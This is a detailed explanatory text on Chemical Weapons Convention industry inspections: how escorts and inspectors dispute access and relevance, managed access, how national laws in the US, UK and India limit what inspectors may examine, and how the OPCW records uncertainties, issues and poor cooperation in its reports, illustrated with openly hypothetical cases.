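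Other requests serve the aim of ruling out Schedule 1 chemicals. The UK government warns companies that inspectors commonly ask about corrosion-resistant reactors, air filters, vapour detectors, high-security fencing, the medicines in the first-aid room and the nearest hospital. Together, these details may show whether the site is prepared for something far more poisonous than it has declared. Defining relevance by the declared chemicals alone would exclude most of this evidence.

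In the United States, the leader of the government's escort team decides whether a request to inspect an area, building, item or record is reasonable. BIS includes this in its rules on what a company consents to when it admits inspectors. The arrangement gives the company a clear answer and spares it from arguing with international officials. But it is hard to reconcile with the treaty at Schedule 2 sites, where the inspectors choose what to inspect. It fits the treaty better at the other sites, where inspectors already need the host's agreement to see records or go beyond the declared plant.

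### Business data that US law excludes

American law further narrows what inspectors may examine. The US Code's *Procedures for inspections*, section 6724 of title 22, starts with a broad rule. An inspection may extend to everything on the premises that bears on compliance, including records, processes, controls, structures and vehicles, unless a warrant or facility agreement provides otherwise. It then excludes eight categories:

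- financial data
- sales and marketing data, other than shipment data
- pricing data
- personnel data
- research data
- patent data
- data that the company keeps to comply with environmental or occupational health rules
- people and vehicles entering the site, and people and personal passenger vehicles leaving it

The exceptions leave inspectors much of what they need to trace a chemical. Shipment data show how much left the site and where it went, so a team can usually do without the rest of the sales file. The last category does not cover lorries leaving the site, which are the vehicles most likely to be carrying the product. Excluding prices and patents hinders the inspectors little.

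The exclusion of environmental and health data is more serious. In Britain, the documents that companies should have ready for inspectors include records of liquid waste, environmental licences and safety assessments for toxic substances. Waste can show what a plant has really been making, and a safety assessment may list a chemical that the production records omit. An American company may keep similar records for environmental regulators, but could argue that the statute bars inspectors from seeing them. Research data raise a similar problem. The treaty counts research laboratories as part of the plant site, so inspectors might be able to enter a laboratory but not read its notebooks.

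All eight exclusions apply unless access is "required by the Convention". This wording let Congress avoid most conflicts with the treaty, but its effect depends on what the Convention requires at each class of site. At a Schedule 2 site, the state has to provide appropriate records to show that nobody has diverted the chemical. If shipment data cannot show this, the excluded sales data should become available. At a Schedule 3 site or other chemical production facility, inspectors can see records only by agreement, so it is harder to argue that the Convention requires any particular file. The exclusions therefore restrict inspectors most at the sites where their treaty rights are already weakest.

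A national statute cannot remove a right that the treaty gives the inspectors. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties states the general rule that a country may not use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. If an American escort obeyed the statute and withheld a record that the Convention required the United States to provide, the United States would still be answerable to the other members. During the inspection, though, the escort would probably follow national law, and the team would have to leave without the record.

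Other American rules can restrict access in the same way. If a company refuses consent to an inspection, BIS will seek an administrative warrant, and the warrant's terms can limit the inspection's scope. Companies also need government authorization to give inspectors technology controlled under US arms export rules. This includes technical data on Schedule 1 chemicals, the subject that inspectors in every class most need to ask about. The restriction has a sensible purpose, since instructions for making nerve agents are dangerous in anyone's hands. Inspectors can also usually confirm that a plant is not making an agent without learning how to make it.

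The statute bars sending any sample from an inspection in the United States to a laboratory abroad, with no exception for what the Convention requires. At Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities, this is compatible with the treaty because the state may refuse off-site analysis altogether. At a Schedule 2 site, the team may send samples away if it considers this necessary, and the Director-General selects the laboratories from those the OPCW has designated. American officials could comply with both the statute and the treaty unless the Director-General chose a laboratory abroad, perhaps so that other countries would trust the result.

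## How escorts object, and how an objection is settled

When inspectors and their hosts disagree about what a mandate covers, the escorts argue the host's side. They are well placed to do so because, under paragraphs 49 and 51 of Part II (in the copy at FAS), they may watch everything the team does, and inspectors must go through them to clear up an ambiguity.

### Two duties that can conflict

The UK government expects its escorts to show that the country complies with the Convention and to keep inspectors within the limits the Convention sets. These duties are usually compatible. For example, an escort who gets a plant manager to explain an odd-looking pipe answers the inspectors' question and removes their reason to look elsewhere.

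The two duties conflict when a request goes slightly beyond the mandate but would be easy to grant. Suppose inspectors at a formaldehyde plant ask how much the company earns from an unrelated product. Answering would suggest that the company has nothing to hide, but later inspection teams might then expect the same answer, even at companies that never agreed to give it. Refusing keeps the inspection within its limits but loses some goodwill. The treaty does not rank the two duties, so the escort has to judge which matters more in each case.

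Indian escorts have the same mix of tasks. Section 19(4) of India's Chemical Weapons Convention Act of 2000 directs them to observe the inspection and clear up any ambiguity. The training manual from India's National Authority adds that they must hold the team to its mandate and protect the company's confidential information.

### The procedure for disputed questions

The treaty spells out only one procedure for handling an objection, in paragraph 46 of Part II:

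1. An inspector questions an employee, with a representative of the state present.
2. The representative objects that the question is not relevant to the inspection.
3. If the team leader disagrees and explains why the question is relevant, the team gives it to the state in writing.
4. If the state refuses to allow an answer, the team may note the refusal, and any explanation, in the part of its report on the state's cooperation.

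When an inspector's question to an employee is put in writing, the government answers it and can consult the company and its lawyers first. A written reply may be more accurate, and it protects an employee who might otherwise have guessed at the answer. But the inspectors no longer hear the employee's own account or see whether the question surprised the employee.

The team leader must also give a reason for the question, which discourages questions asked out of curiosity. The state does not have to justify its objection, although an unexplained refusal would look worse in the report. Paragraph 46 sets no deadline for the written reply, so a team at a site with a 24-hour limit should write its question down as soon as the escort objects. A reply that arrives at the debriefing comes too late for the inspectors to follow it up in the plant.

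Read literally, the procedure covers only questions to staff. Requests to open a building or see a file come under other paragraphs. A team leader can sometimes bring such a request under the procedure by turning it into a question. If an escort will not produce a stock record, an inspector can ask the warehouse manager how much was in stock that day and how the manager knows.

### Nobody on site can rule on the dispute

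A dispute under paragraph 46 ends with an entry in the team's report because nobody at the plant has authority to decide who is right. The team leader can insist that a question is relevant, but the escort can still block the answer. The escort cannot make the team withdraw the question or leave the refusal out of the report.

The rules are clearer for some other disputes. When the team arrives in the country, the state may exclude any equipment that does not match the approved description or lacks the right authentication. The two sides then lock it away under a joint seal until the inspectors leave. Disagreements about safety rules can go to the Director-General under an OPCW policy that India's National Authority reproduces in its manual, but the inspection still does not proceed unless the state agrees.

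When an inspection in the United States needs a warrant, a judge helps set its scope, because the U.S. Code requires the warrant to list the items, documents and areas to be searched. However, the judge normally hears only the government's side and rules before the inspection starts. Under this procedure, neither the company nor the OPCW can take a dispute that arises during the inspection to that judge.

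A neutral referee on site would be hard to arrange. The OPCW would have to send another person on each of nearly 200 visits a year, and governments would have to let that person overrule them about their own factories. A referee on call in The Hague would cost less, but would have to judge a pipe or an invoice from a description. The negotiators settled for a written record instead. It leaves the dispute open, but lets officials examine both positions later, without the time pressure of an inspection.

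### What limits the escorts

Under paragraph 41, escorts must not delay or hinder the team. One objection can't break this rule, since the treaty gives the state a right to object, but a long series of weak objections could. The team leader could list the objections in the report, where the pattern would be easier to see than it was on site.

Under paragraph 44, inspectors may also call headquarters at any time during their stay in the country. They may use their own approved equipment and send messages in code, so the team leader can discuss a dispute without the escorts listening in. Under British guidance, companies also provide a line so the team can send a situation report to The Hague at the end of each day. Headquarters can advise the leader to press the point or drop it, and the Secretariat can contact the government directly but cannot give the escorts orders.

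Paragraph 51 limits the escorts more, because it requires the state to clear up ambiguities. A sincere effort is not enough if the ambiguity remains. An escort who rejects one question must therefore settle the underlying doubt another way. The state can choose the method, which makes this duty easier to accept than a duty to answer every question.

Once a government has received notice of an inspection, paragraph 5 bars it from seeking the removal of anyone on the team, so it can't get rid of a persistent inspector halfway through. It can object to that inspector afterwards without giving a reason, and the objection takes effect after 30 days. This could make some inspectors reluctant to press a government they expect to visit again.

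### What national authorities tell their escorts

The published instructions differ most on who decides whether a request is acceptable.

| Country | Who deals with the inspectors | What escorts watch for | Alternatives they can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Two officials and a technical adviser, in consultation with the company | Activity outside the Convention; risks to confidential information | Covering equipment, removing papers, admitting fewer inspectors, letting inspectors choose buildings or files |
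| India | Escort officers, in consultation with the company | Activity outside the mandate; risks to confidential information | Negotiated managed access; a formal process for disputes over access or confidentiality |
| United States | A Host Team Leader, in consultation with the company | Requests that are unreasonable or outside the scope; release of controlled technology | Similar measures to Britain's, plus planned routes |
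| Singapore | Officers acting as intermediaries | Confidentiality and the country's treaty obligations | Not listed |

The British instructions rely mostly on discussion to handle objections. Escorts seek clarification for the company, deal with the inspectors' enquiries from a nearby room and help to protect trade secrets. They do not claim a general right to decide what is reasonable.

Indian escorts have a more formal role. If an ambiguity concerns access or confidentiality, they should set up a process for resolving it, guided by the Convention and the decisions of its members, though the manual does not specify the steps. *Verification*, by India's National Authority for the CWC, also describes the records check as strictly confined to products covered by the inspection. An escort could cite this if a team asked for an unrelated product's production figures.

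American instructions give the escorts the most authority, since the Host Team Leader decides which requests are reasonable. According to BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, the host team must also help demonstrate compliance and protect confidential information. Its leader therefore rules on disputes while representing one side. The OPCW need not accept the ruling as a correct reading of the treaty, but inspectors cannot enter a room without the host's cooperation.

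Under section 6723 of the U.S. Code, an FBI agent must join every inspection of a chemical company, and employees of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not attend. The ban presumably reassures companies that showing a waste tank to the OPCW will not lead to an environmental fine. In the early years of inspections, the US government typically sent six to eight officials as well as the FBI agent, so the hosts outnumbered a normal OPCW team.

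Under section 6727, the president can go further and refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security. The treaty's rules for routine inspections contain no such exception, and the UK government tells companies there that member states cannot refuse an OPCW inspection. A presidential refusal would therefore start a dispute between the United States and the OPCW that escorts could not settle on site.

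According to Singapore Customs, the officers visit a company before an inspection to clarify its scope and see whether the site is ready. This can prevent some objections. For example, a company that knows inspectors will ask about the medical room can remove patients' names from its files in advance, instead of arguing about them when the inspectors arrive.

### Managed access as a compromise

Most disagreements about confidential information can be settled by compromise, because the inspectors seldom need all the information the company wants to protect. Managed access lets the company hide the sensitive part and show the rest, for example by covering a control panel, removing unrelated papers from an office or logging off a computer. If too many rooms are sensitive, the inspectors can choose a few to enter.

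The treaty's rules on confidentiality, which India's National Authority summarises, allow a state to point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspection team must consider the state's proposals for protecting them at any stage of the visit, but does not have to accept one that would prevent it from doing its job.

The UK government advises companies to use these measures sparingly. It warns that if a site uses them routinely, inspectors will suspect that the company is breaking the rules and will ask for more information. A company that uses managed access must still show that it complies. If it covers a reactor, its staff have to prove in some other way what the reactor is doing, which may take extra time.

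Some American methods are harder for inspectors to notice. BIS suggests planning tour routes that avoid sensitive areas, and "hide in place", which means not drawing attention to the equipment. Covering equipment is more likely to arouse suspicion, but it is the fairer compromise because inspectors can see that something is covered and ask about it, whereas they may never know about a room their route bypasses. Planned routes are less risky if the team sees the whole site first, and BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* recommends an orientation tour that includes undeclared plants.

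Companies can also avoid disputes by carefully drawing the boundary of the declared area before the inspection. An older edition of BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* advised them to keep this area as small as possible, to restrict access and prevent irrelevant questions. That is reasonable if the boundary follows the treaty's definitions. But if a company drew it mainly to keep inspectors out, the company would get its way on access before the inspectors knew there was anything to dispute.

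### What refusing access can cost the company

In Britain, a company's legal risk depends partly on what the escorts ask it to do. Once an inspection has been officially authorised, section 26 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* makes it an offence to refuse, without reasonable excuse, a request from an escort or police constable that is meant to facilitate the inspection. Wilfully obstructing an inspector or escort is also an offence.

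The refusal offence does not mention requests from inspectors. If an inspector asks to enter a storeroom and the escort supports the company's objection, the company has probably not committed this offence by keeping the door shut. If the escort then asks the company to open it, the company needs a reasonable excuse to keep refusing. Because the escort can change position, the company has good reason to explain its concerns early.

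An American company can lawfully withhold its initial consent "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then get a warrant. To get one, the government must show the judge, among other things, that the inspection will not exceed the treaty's time limit unless the owner, operator or agent in charge agrees. A company that insists on a warrant may therefore gain a say over extra time, which the treaty does not give it. But wilfully refusing or impeding an inspection that the law authorises is illegal. In India, refusal, delay and obstruction are offences under section 21 of the 2000 act.

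### The few disputes on the public record

Public accounts of disputes during industry inspections are rare. The inspection reports are confidential, and OPCW media rules bar team members from commenting publicly on a particular inspection without the Director-General's authorisation. A government that won an argument with inspectors also has little reason to draw its critics' attention to it.

One exception comes from the United States, where OPCW industry inspections began in May 2000. In the first eighteen months of the industry programme there, the US government and OPCW teams disagreed several times over how to interpret the inspection rules, including how much access inspectors should have. BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006) reported that the two sides had since resolved these differences, but it did not name the sites or describe the requests.

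The Americans began giving fuller orientation tours and published guidance on where a plant or plant site begins and ends, and OPCW teams got better at explaining their access requests. These changes addressed the causes of repeated arguments, which an entry in one confidential report could not have done alone. However, this account comes only from the American side, and BIS had an interest in showing American companies that it could protect them.

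The British government reports that most of its inspections finish without incident or unresolved issues. Disputes may be rare, or escorts and inspectors may settle them before they become formal objections. The three cases below are therefore invented, but they follow the published rules.

### Case 1: records from before the look-back period

On 1 June 2026, inspectors at a British Schedule 2 site draw up a mass balance for thiodiglycol from January 2023 onwards.

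| Entry | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January 2023 | 30 |
| Produced since then | 400 |
| Delivered since then | 405 |
| Stock on 1 June 2026 | 25 |

Opening stock and production add up to 430 tonnes, as do deliveries and remaining stock, so the figures balance. But nobody has checked the opening stock. If it was really 36 tonnes, 6 tonnes are missing and the balance does not show it. The inspectors ask for the warehouse records for December 2022.

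The escort objects that British practice is to cover the three previous calendar years, and that going back further requires agreement. The team leader replies that every tonne of error in the opening stock produces a tonne of error in the result. This is a good answer because one aim of the inspection is to rule out diversion. The treaty's inspection rules also set no three-year limit.

The inspectors and the company can compromise on a single document. The company produces the stock count from 31 December 2022, with the entries for other chemicals hidden. The count shows 30 tonnes, and the inspectors move on. If the company refused, the inspectors would have to report that they had accepted the opening stock figure without verifying it.

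The escort would be right to object to a request for all the records from 2022. The inspectors need a starting figure, and a fourth year of invoices would add work without making that figure more reliable. The objection would also be stronger at a formaldehyde plant, where the team needs the host's agreement to see records and is checking the previous year's production.

### Case 2: a research laboratory outside the declared plant

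At the site with eight production buildings, the declared building now makes formaldehyde. The inspectors notice large air filters on the roof of a separate research laboratory and ask to go in. The company is developing a new catalyst there and does not want outsiders to see it.

The escort checks what kind of laboratory it is. If it tested samples from the declared plant, it would be part of that plant. A research laboratory belongs only to the wider site, so inspectors need the host's agreement on how much access they get. But the escort can't dismiss the request as outside the mandate. Under the specimen mandate in the Indian manual, inspectors are to request access to other parts of a site if they need to clear up an ambiguity, for example about the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals.

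The escort proposes that two inspectors enter, that staff cover the catalyst equipment, and that the inspectors choose three of the ten rooms. If one room contained illicit work and the inspectors chose at random, they would have a 30 per cent chance of finding it. They can improve their chances by choosing the rooms directly below the filters. They should name the rooms only when they are ready to enter, so that nobody has time to clear one.

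The company could also show a list of every chemical in the laboratory, or search its database for Schedule 1 chemicals. BIS recommends both to American companies. Either could quickly reassure inspectors at an honest site but would not reveal a chemical that someone had deliberately left out of the records, so the inspectors still have a good reason to look inside.

Most likely, the inspectors find that the filters protect staff who work with a potent medicine. The laboratory manager shows them the safety assessment, which settles the question. If the company kept the inspectors out, they could have the filters photographed and would have to notify the Secretariat immediately that they could not resolve the ambiguity. An unresolved ambiguity here would be more serious than the missing stock count, because ruling out Schedule 1 chemicals is one of the inspection's main aims.

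A British escort would find it hard to support a complete refusal, because the UK government advises companies in all three classes to arrange access to their research facilities before the inspectors arrive.

### Case 3: a question about a customer's prices

A Schedule 2 site has sold 6 tonnes of thiodiglycol to a buyer that has not ordered it before or since. An inspector asks the sales manager what the buyer paid. The escort objects that prices are not relevant to the inspection.

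The team leader answers that an unusual price could indicate diversion, and the team puts the question to the state in writing. The escort consults the company, which fears the figure could reach a competitor. The state replies that the price was within 10 per cent of the site's average for that year. This answer deals with the suspicion without revealing the price. To check it, the inspectors could ask to see that year's invoices with the customers' names covered.

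BIS accepts this kind of substitute in principle. It wrote in 2006 that a company may protect confidential information, even when it relates to the mandate, if the inspectors can achieve their aims in another way. An American escort could also rely on the law that excludes pricing data from inspection unless the Convention requires it. But because of that exception, the two sides would still disagree about whether the inspectors need the price.

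If the state refuses to give any answer, the team may note the refusal and the state's explanation. The team still knows who bought the chemical, how much, and when it left the site. If those records balance, the team could probably confirm the company's figures without the price. The refusal would matter more if the delivery papers were also incomplete, because the inspectors would then have little evidence that the sale was genuine.

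At a Schedule 3 site, the escort would have a better case for refusing. Checking for diversion is not one of the treaty's aims there, so the team leader would have to connect the price to the accuracy of the declaration or to a possible Schedule 1 chemical. A high price for an ordinary shipment of phosgene would rarely be enough to establish either connection.

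## How an open question is written into the report

In the earlier example of a site with eight production buildings, the declared building makes formaldehyde and unlabelled drums stand outside another. The warehouse manager thinks they hold spent solvent but cannot find the waste paperwork, and the escort refuses to have a drum opened or to let the team into the building. The inspection ends at 10:00 on Tuesday, 2 June 2026, with the question still open. Part II of the Verification Annex, in the copy at FAS, sets out what happens next.

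| Step | Paragraph | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team tells the Secretariat that it cannot remove an ambiguity | 51 | Immediately | 2 June |
| Team completes its preliminary findings and reviews them with the hosts | 60 | 24 hours after the inspection | 3 June, 10:00 |
| Inspectors prepare the final report | 62 | 10 days after the inspection | 12 June |
| State adds written comments | 63 | "Immediately" | Before 2 July |
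| Report goes to the Director-General | 63 | 30 days after the inspection | 2 July |
| Director-General asks the state for clarification | 64 | None | Open |
| Director-General informs the Executive Council | 65 | "Without delay" if the uncertainty cannot be removed | Open |

The inspectors message headquarters before the debriefing, so their superiors can still suggest another way to settle the matter. Paragraph 51 also requires them to include the unresolved question in their report, with any relevant clarifications and copies of the photographs. The report sent to The Hague therefore contains the manager's guess about solvent and a photograph of the drums.

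The preliminary findings follow a standard form. The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2015), which cover other chemical production facilities, put open questions under the heading "Pending Issues". Under paragraph 60, the escort's countersignature shows only that the state has taken notice of the contents, so the escort can sign without conceding that the drums are suspicious or that the question was fair.

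Paragraph 60 requires a state to countersign the findings, so a state that disagrees with them should put its objections in writing and sign anyway. The manual from India's National Authority provides for attaching such comments to the preliminary findings.

The final report replaces the heading "Pending Issues" with two others, "Issues Requiring Further Attention" and "Uncertainties". The team leader completes this report in The Hague, so the formal choice between the two headings comes after the host has signed. The choice should rarely be a surprise, because according to the UK government the two sides will already have discussed any key issue on site. The British authority and the company still check the final report against the preliminary findings, but only the team leader signs it.

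### What each mark means

Inspectors can mark a problem in the report in three ways. A *request for further information in declarations* covers a small difference between what the state declared and what the inspectors found. British examples are the site's name, owner or address, the number of plants, the product codes and the production range. The team recommends a correction, and the state makes it in its next declaration.

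This mark's official name, "Gather any further information to be provided in declarations", is easier to understand in the OPCW's template, where it appears among the mandated aims and operational instructions. Gathering these details is one of the team's tasks, and the result is advice.

An *issue requiring further attention* records a significant error or omission in a declaration. The UK government's examples are a plant that should have been declared, undeclared work with another scheduled chemical, and considerably wrong figures for production, processing or consumption. The issue stays open until the company and the national authority act on it, for example by correcting and resubmitting the declaration.

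An *uncertainty* is a point that the inspection was meant to verify but the inspectors could not confirm. In one of two British examples, records are missing or the company withholds them, so the team cannot draw up a mass balance. In the other, the team sees too little of the site to verify that there are no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

| | Request for further information | Issue requiring further attention | Uncertainty |
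|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspectors know | The declaration has a minor error | The declaration has a significant error or omission | They cannot tell whether a required point is true |
| What the state should do | Correct the next declaration | Act now, usually by resubmitting the declaration | Provide the missing clarification |
| Source of the mark | Secretariat's templates | Secretariat's templates | Treaty, paragraphs 64 and 65 |

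Whether a wrong figure leads to a request or an issue depends on the size of the error. The British guide gives no percentage at which a figure becomes "considerably" wrong, so the Secretariat has to use judgement. If a company declared 400 tonnes and the records show 404, a request would probably be enough, but the state should expect an issue if they show 520.

An uncertainty differs from both in what the inspectors could find out. They can record an issue after a fully successful inspection, because finding errors is part of their job. In 2017 the Secretariat met its aims at every inspection but still registered issues at 24 of them, according to the OPCW (2018).

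The drums do not fit the first two marks, because the inspectors have found nothing wrong with the declaration. They still have to decide whether they can confirm that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. If the laboratories, the medical room and the rest of the site all suggest ordinary production, the inspectors may confirm this and just describe the drums in the report. If the building beside the drums has the kind of ventilation that highly toxic work requires, the inspectors should record an uncertainty.

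### Where the marks come from

The treaty's reporting rules mention only "uncertainties" and do not define the word. The other two marks come from the Secretariat's reporting practice. The treaty requires a "standardized format" for the preliminary findings but does not specify its design.

The Secretariat issued revised templates for Schedule 1 facilities in June 2010 and for the three commercial classes in September 2011, so that different teams would report the same kinds of information, according to the OPCW's *Refinements in the Conduct of Inspections* (2013). Teams were already using the "issue" mark then, because the same document counts issues from inspections in 2010 and 2011. The templates for other chemical production facilities were revised again in 2015. The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) then introduced new forms for the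 scheduled classes, and the Schedule 1 form has the same headings for all three marks.

The Secretariat discussed the 2015 and 2016 revisions with member states and then sent them the templates for information. The marks therefore carry less legal weight than the treaty. A state's duty to correct a false declaration comes from Article VI, and the mark only identifies the part to correct.

The two milder marks also fill a gap in the Convention, which, as Ralf Trapp points out, does not rank breaches by severity. Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators and later worked at the Secretariat, describes in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) how the OPCW treated many administrative failures as "implementation deficiencies" and offered help. It avoided the term "non-compliance" because it did not want to create political animosity.

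This approach is hard to reconcile with paragraph 65, which requires the Director-General to inform the Executive Council if the facts suggest that a state has not met its obligations. Declaring plants is an obligation, so on a literal reading the Director-General should report every undeclared plant to the Council. The "issue" mark lets the Secretariat deal with the national authority first.

That is a sensible way to handle clerical errors, since the Council would learn little from them. But it also gives the Secretariat discretion that the paragraph does not mention. A government that deliberately left out a plant could correct its declaration and call the omission an oversight, and the Council might never consider whether to believe it.

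### Poor cooperation, comments and dissent

The final report keeps the state's behaviour separate from the inspectors' findings about the plant. Section 5 of the 2015 template covers the inspected state's cooperation, including any blocked questions, and the summary includes a short version. Section 4 covers incidents that affected the inspection, such as a computer failure or equipment that the state excluded at the airport.

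The same event can belong in two sections of the report. In the drums example, the refusal to open the building belongs under cooperation, and the resulting gap in the evidence may belong under uncertainties. A refusal may leave no gap if the team finds another way to verify the point, and an uncertainty may remain even with a helpful host if the records no longer exist. Readers in The Hague need both sections to tell these cases apart.

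The annexes also contain some evidence of a refusal. Annex B lists the buildings and areas that the team entered or inspected, and Annex E lists its interviews. If the building beside the drums is missing from Annex B, a reader can see that the team did not get in, even if section 5 describes the discussion politely.

The state's comments go in Annex F. Under paragraph 63, they must accompany the report to the Director-General, but the paragraph gives the state no right to change the text. The state must comment "immediately", but the treaty does not set a number of days. If the report arrives on the tenth day, at most 20 days remain before it is due with the Director-General. If it takes the usual two weeks, about 16 days remain. British companies can also suggest amendments to the final report, but rarely do.

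Annex G is for inspectors who disagree with their colleagues. Paragraph 62 allows the report to include differing observations, so an inspector who thinks the drums should be recorded as an uncertainty can say so even if the team leader disagrees. This is a useful safeguard, since the leader may revise the text after talking to superiors who never saw the plant. But it depends on the inspector being willing to dissent in a small team, and most teams at other chemical production facilities have just two people, according to the 2013 review.

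### How a question is closed

A request for further information is easy to close because the state includes the correction in its next declaration, and nobody needs to keep the inspection file open until then.

An issue requires an exchange with the Secretariat in The Hague. If inspectors find an undeclared plant, for example, the company has to reconstruct its figures, the national authority has to check them and submit a corrected declaration, and the Secretariat has to be satisfied with the result. The team normally finishes the final report before the state has acted, so the report cannot record the outcome. Anyone who wants to know how an issue ended also needs the later correspondence.

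According to India's National Authority, the Secretariat takes up any unresolved issues, ambiguities and uncertainties with the national authority. If there are none, it archives the report. In Britain, if nothing is pending, the OPCW and the national authority each close their file once the report has gone to the Director-General. The OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) places the closure of inspection files at the end of the inspection cycle.

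An open issue does not extend the treaty's deadlines. The report is due to the Director-General after 30 days, even if the state needs three months to correct its declaration. The Director-General may therefore receive a report whose most important entry is still unresolved.

The contents of a closed file should remain available, because one missing delivery note is trivial but the same gap at three successive inspections would be worth investigating. *Verification* (2015), a report by a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, recommended new templates that would let the Secretariat store whole inspection reports as searchable documents. It also recommended analysing inspection results together with declarations and other information about a state, instead of treating each result separately.

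### What the Director-General and the Council must do

Paragraph 64 gives the Director-General two separate reasons to ask a state for clarification: uncertainties in the report, and cooperation that fell below the required standard. A government that obstructed the team can therefore expect questions even if the inspectors verified everything.

The rule for informing the Council is narrower. Under paragraph 65, the Director-General must do so if the uncertainties cannot be removed, or if the facts suggest that the state has not met its obligations. Poor cooperation alone is not a listed reason. But the state has a duty to clear up ambiguities, so its refusal to explain the drums could itself suggest that it has not met an obligation.

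Paragraph 65 requires the Director-General to inform the Council "without delay" once either condition is met, but the Director-General decides whether one has been met. The treaty sets no deadline for the state's clarification and does not say how many attempts to allow. A cautious Director-General could keep writing to a government for months in the hope of an answer, and the duty to inform the Council would not apply until it was clear that no answer would resolve the question. A fixed period, such as 60 days, would give the state time to find lost papers and prevent indefinite correspondence.

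Paragraph 64 does not give inspectors a right to return to the plant either. The state can invite them back, or it can send documents. In the drums example, the waste contractor's collection receipt and a laboratory analysis would probably satisfy the Director-General if the drum numbers matched the photographs. A letter repeating that the drums contained solvent would add nothing to what the warehouse manager had already told the inspectors.

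If the question does reach the Council, the Council makes the political and legal assessment, according to Trapp. The Secretariat establishes the facts, so its inspectors' report does not decide whether the state has broken the treaty. The negotiators left this division somewhat vague, since some of them thought each member state should judge compliance for itself. Trapp infers from the voting rules that the Council has the power to judge compliance.

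The Council can consult the state and ask it to put things right within a set time. If that fails, it can recommend measures to the Conference of the States Parties, which can restrict the state's rights and privileges in the OPCW. In especially grave cases, the Council can go directly to the United Nations Security Council or General Assembly. Substantive decisions need the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28 of 41. In practice the Council worked mostly by consensus for its first 15 years, and Trapp notes that it delayed or avoided decisions when members could not agree.

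Council members may also know less than the inspectors. The treaty's confidentiality rules require the Secretariat to put the report's contents into a less sensitive form, if necessary, before passing them on to others. The Council might learn that inspectors could not account for 6 tonnes of thiodiglycol, but not which customer had bought it. This protects the company but can make the uncertainty harder to judge.

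### Four hard examples

Suppose a company declares the address of its head office instead of its plant, which is 30 kilometres away. The escorts take the inspectors to the plant, and the lease and company registration confirm its location. This calls for a request for further information, since the team knows the correct address and the state can include it in the next declaration.

The case is harder if the declared address turns out to be a second chemical works. Its production may also be declarable, but the mandate covers only the named site. The OPCW noted in 2013 that the Convention has no provision for hosts to give a team information about other sites, such as an undeclared works nearby. The Secretariat said it would continue to use such information and look for better ways to report it. The inspectors should therefore pass on what they have learned.

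How an undeclared plant is marked in the report depends partly on the class of site. If inspectors at an "other chemical production facility" count four plants instead of the declared three, the British guide treats the difference as minor. Declarations for these sites give only an approximate number of plants, and the fourth may make the same ordinary products as the rest. An undeclared plant making thiodiglycol is an issue requiring further attention, because the state has left out a plant whose chemicals it must account for individually.

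Sometimes the inspectors and the state disagree about whether a plant is declarable. In its 2013 review, the Secretariat found that some governments declared plants that made mixtures of carbon-based chemicals or used biological processes, while others did not. Member states need to agree on a common interpretation to settle such a dispute, since resubmitting one declaration does not resolve it.

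If the inspectors cannot enter the undeclared plant, they may also have to record an uncertainty. If they enter and find a nerve agent in production, none of the three marks is adequate, because the inspectors are no longer uncertain and the problem is far more serious than a paperwork error. These facts would suggest a breach, and paragraph 65 would require the Director-General to inform the Council without delay.

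Suppose a flood at a Schedule 2 site has destroyed the delivery notes for 30 of the 405 tonnes of thiodiglycol the company delivered. The inspectors check the haulier's invoices and the customers' receipts instead. If these account for all 30 tonnes, the mass balance holds and there is no uncertainty. If they account for only 24, the inspectors cannot rule out that someone diverted the other 6, even if they saw the water damage themselves.

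If a company's records prove that it made 520 tonnes instead of the declared 400, the team records an issue, provided it can trace the full amount. A company that lost its records may get the more serious mark, an uncertainty, even though it declared everything correctly. This ranking makes sense because the inspection is meant to rule out diversion, which the team can do if a careless company has complete records. At a formaldehyde plant, the same loss of records might not matter, because the team has to confirm only a production range and the surviving sales records could be enough.

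An escort keeps inspectors out of a locked room near a laboratory, so the team cannot confirm the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals and records an uncertainty. Three weeks later, the national authority uses floor plans, dated photographs and the company's access log to show that the room contains only personnel files.

The team was justified in recording the uncertainty, because it had no way of knowing what was in the room. The later evidence should remove that uncertainty under paragraph 64, and the Council need not hear of it. But the team should still record the refusal in the section on cooperation. If inspectors had to drop the entry whenever a room proved harmless, hosts could refuse access first and look for an explanation afterwards.

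If the team had enough evidence without seeing the room, the refusal belongs only in the section on cooperation. For example, the inspectors might have seen the laboratory's chemical inventory, its ventilation and all the adjoining rooms, and been satisfied. A team should not record an uncertainty to punish a difficult escort, because the record of uncertainty concerns what the inspectors could verify.

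### Suspicion or missing evidence

Readers can take an uncertainty as a neutral statement that evidence is missing, or as a sign that the state may be breaking the treaty.

The wording of paragraph 65 supports the neutral reading. It uses "or" to list uncertainties that cannot be removed and facts that suggest a breach as alternatives. If every uncertainty already suggested a breach, the drafters would hardly have needed both. The inspectors' role also fits this reading, since their report must be factual and others judge compliance. Honest companies can also have trouble proving that something is absent. The OPCW pointed out that confirming the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals means verifying everything that happens on the site, which is harder than confirming that a chemical is there.

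The UK government takes the more suspicious view, warning companies that an uncertainty suggests to all member states that the inspected state is not compliant, because nobody can confirm that chemicals on its territory have not been diverted or that it is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. The treaty's design also gives this reading some support, since states accept inspections to demonstrate compliance and have several chances to supply missing information. If a government still has no answer after the visit, the debriefing, the comments and the Director-General's enquiry, other members can reasonably ask why.

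A hypothetical example shows how both readings can be partly right. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 inspected sites are cheating, and that an uncertainty arises at half of the cheating sites and at one in 200 of the honest ones. There would be 50 uncertainties at cheating sites and about 500 at honest ones. An uncertainty would be a hundred times more likely at a cheating site, but only about 9 per cent of uncertainties would come from cheating sites.

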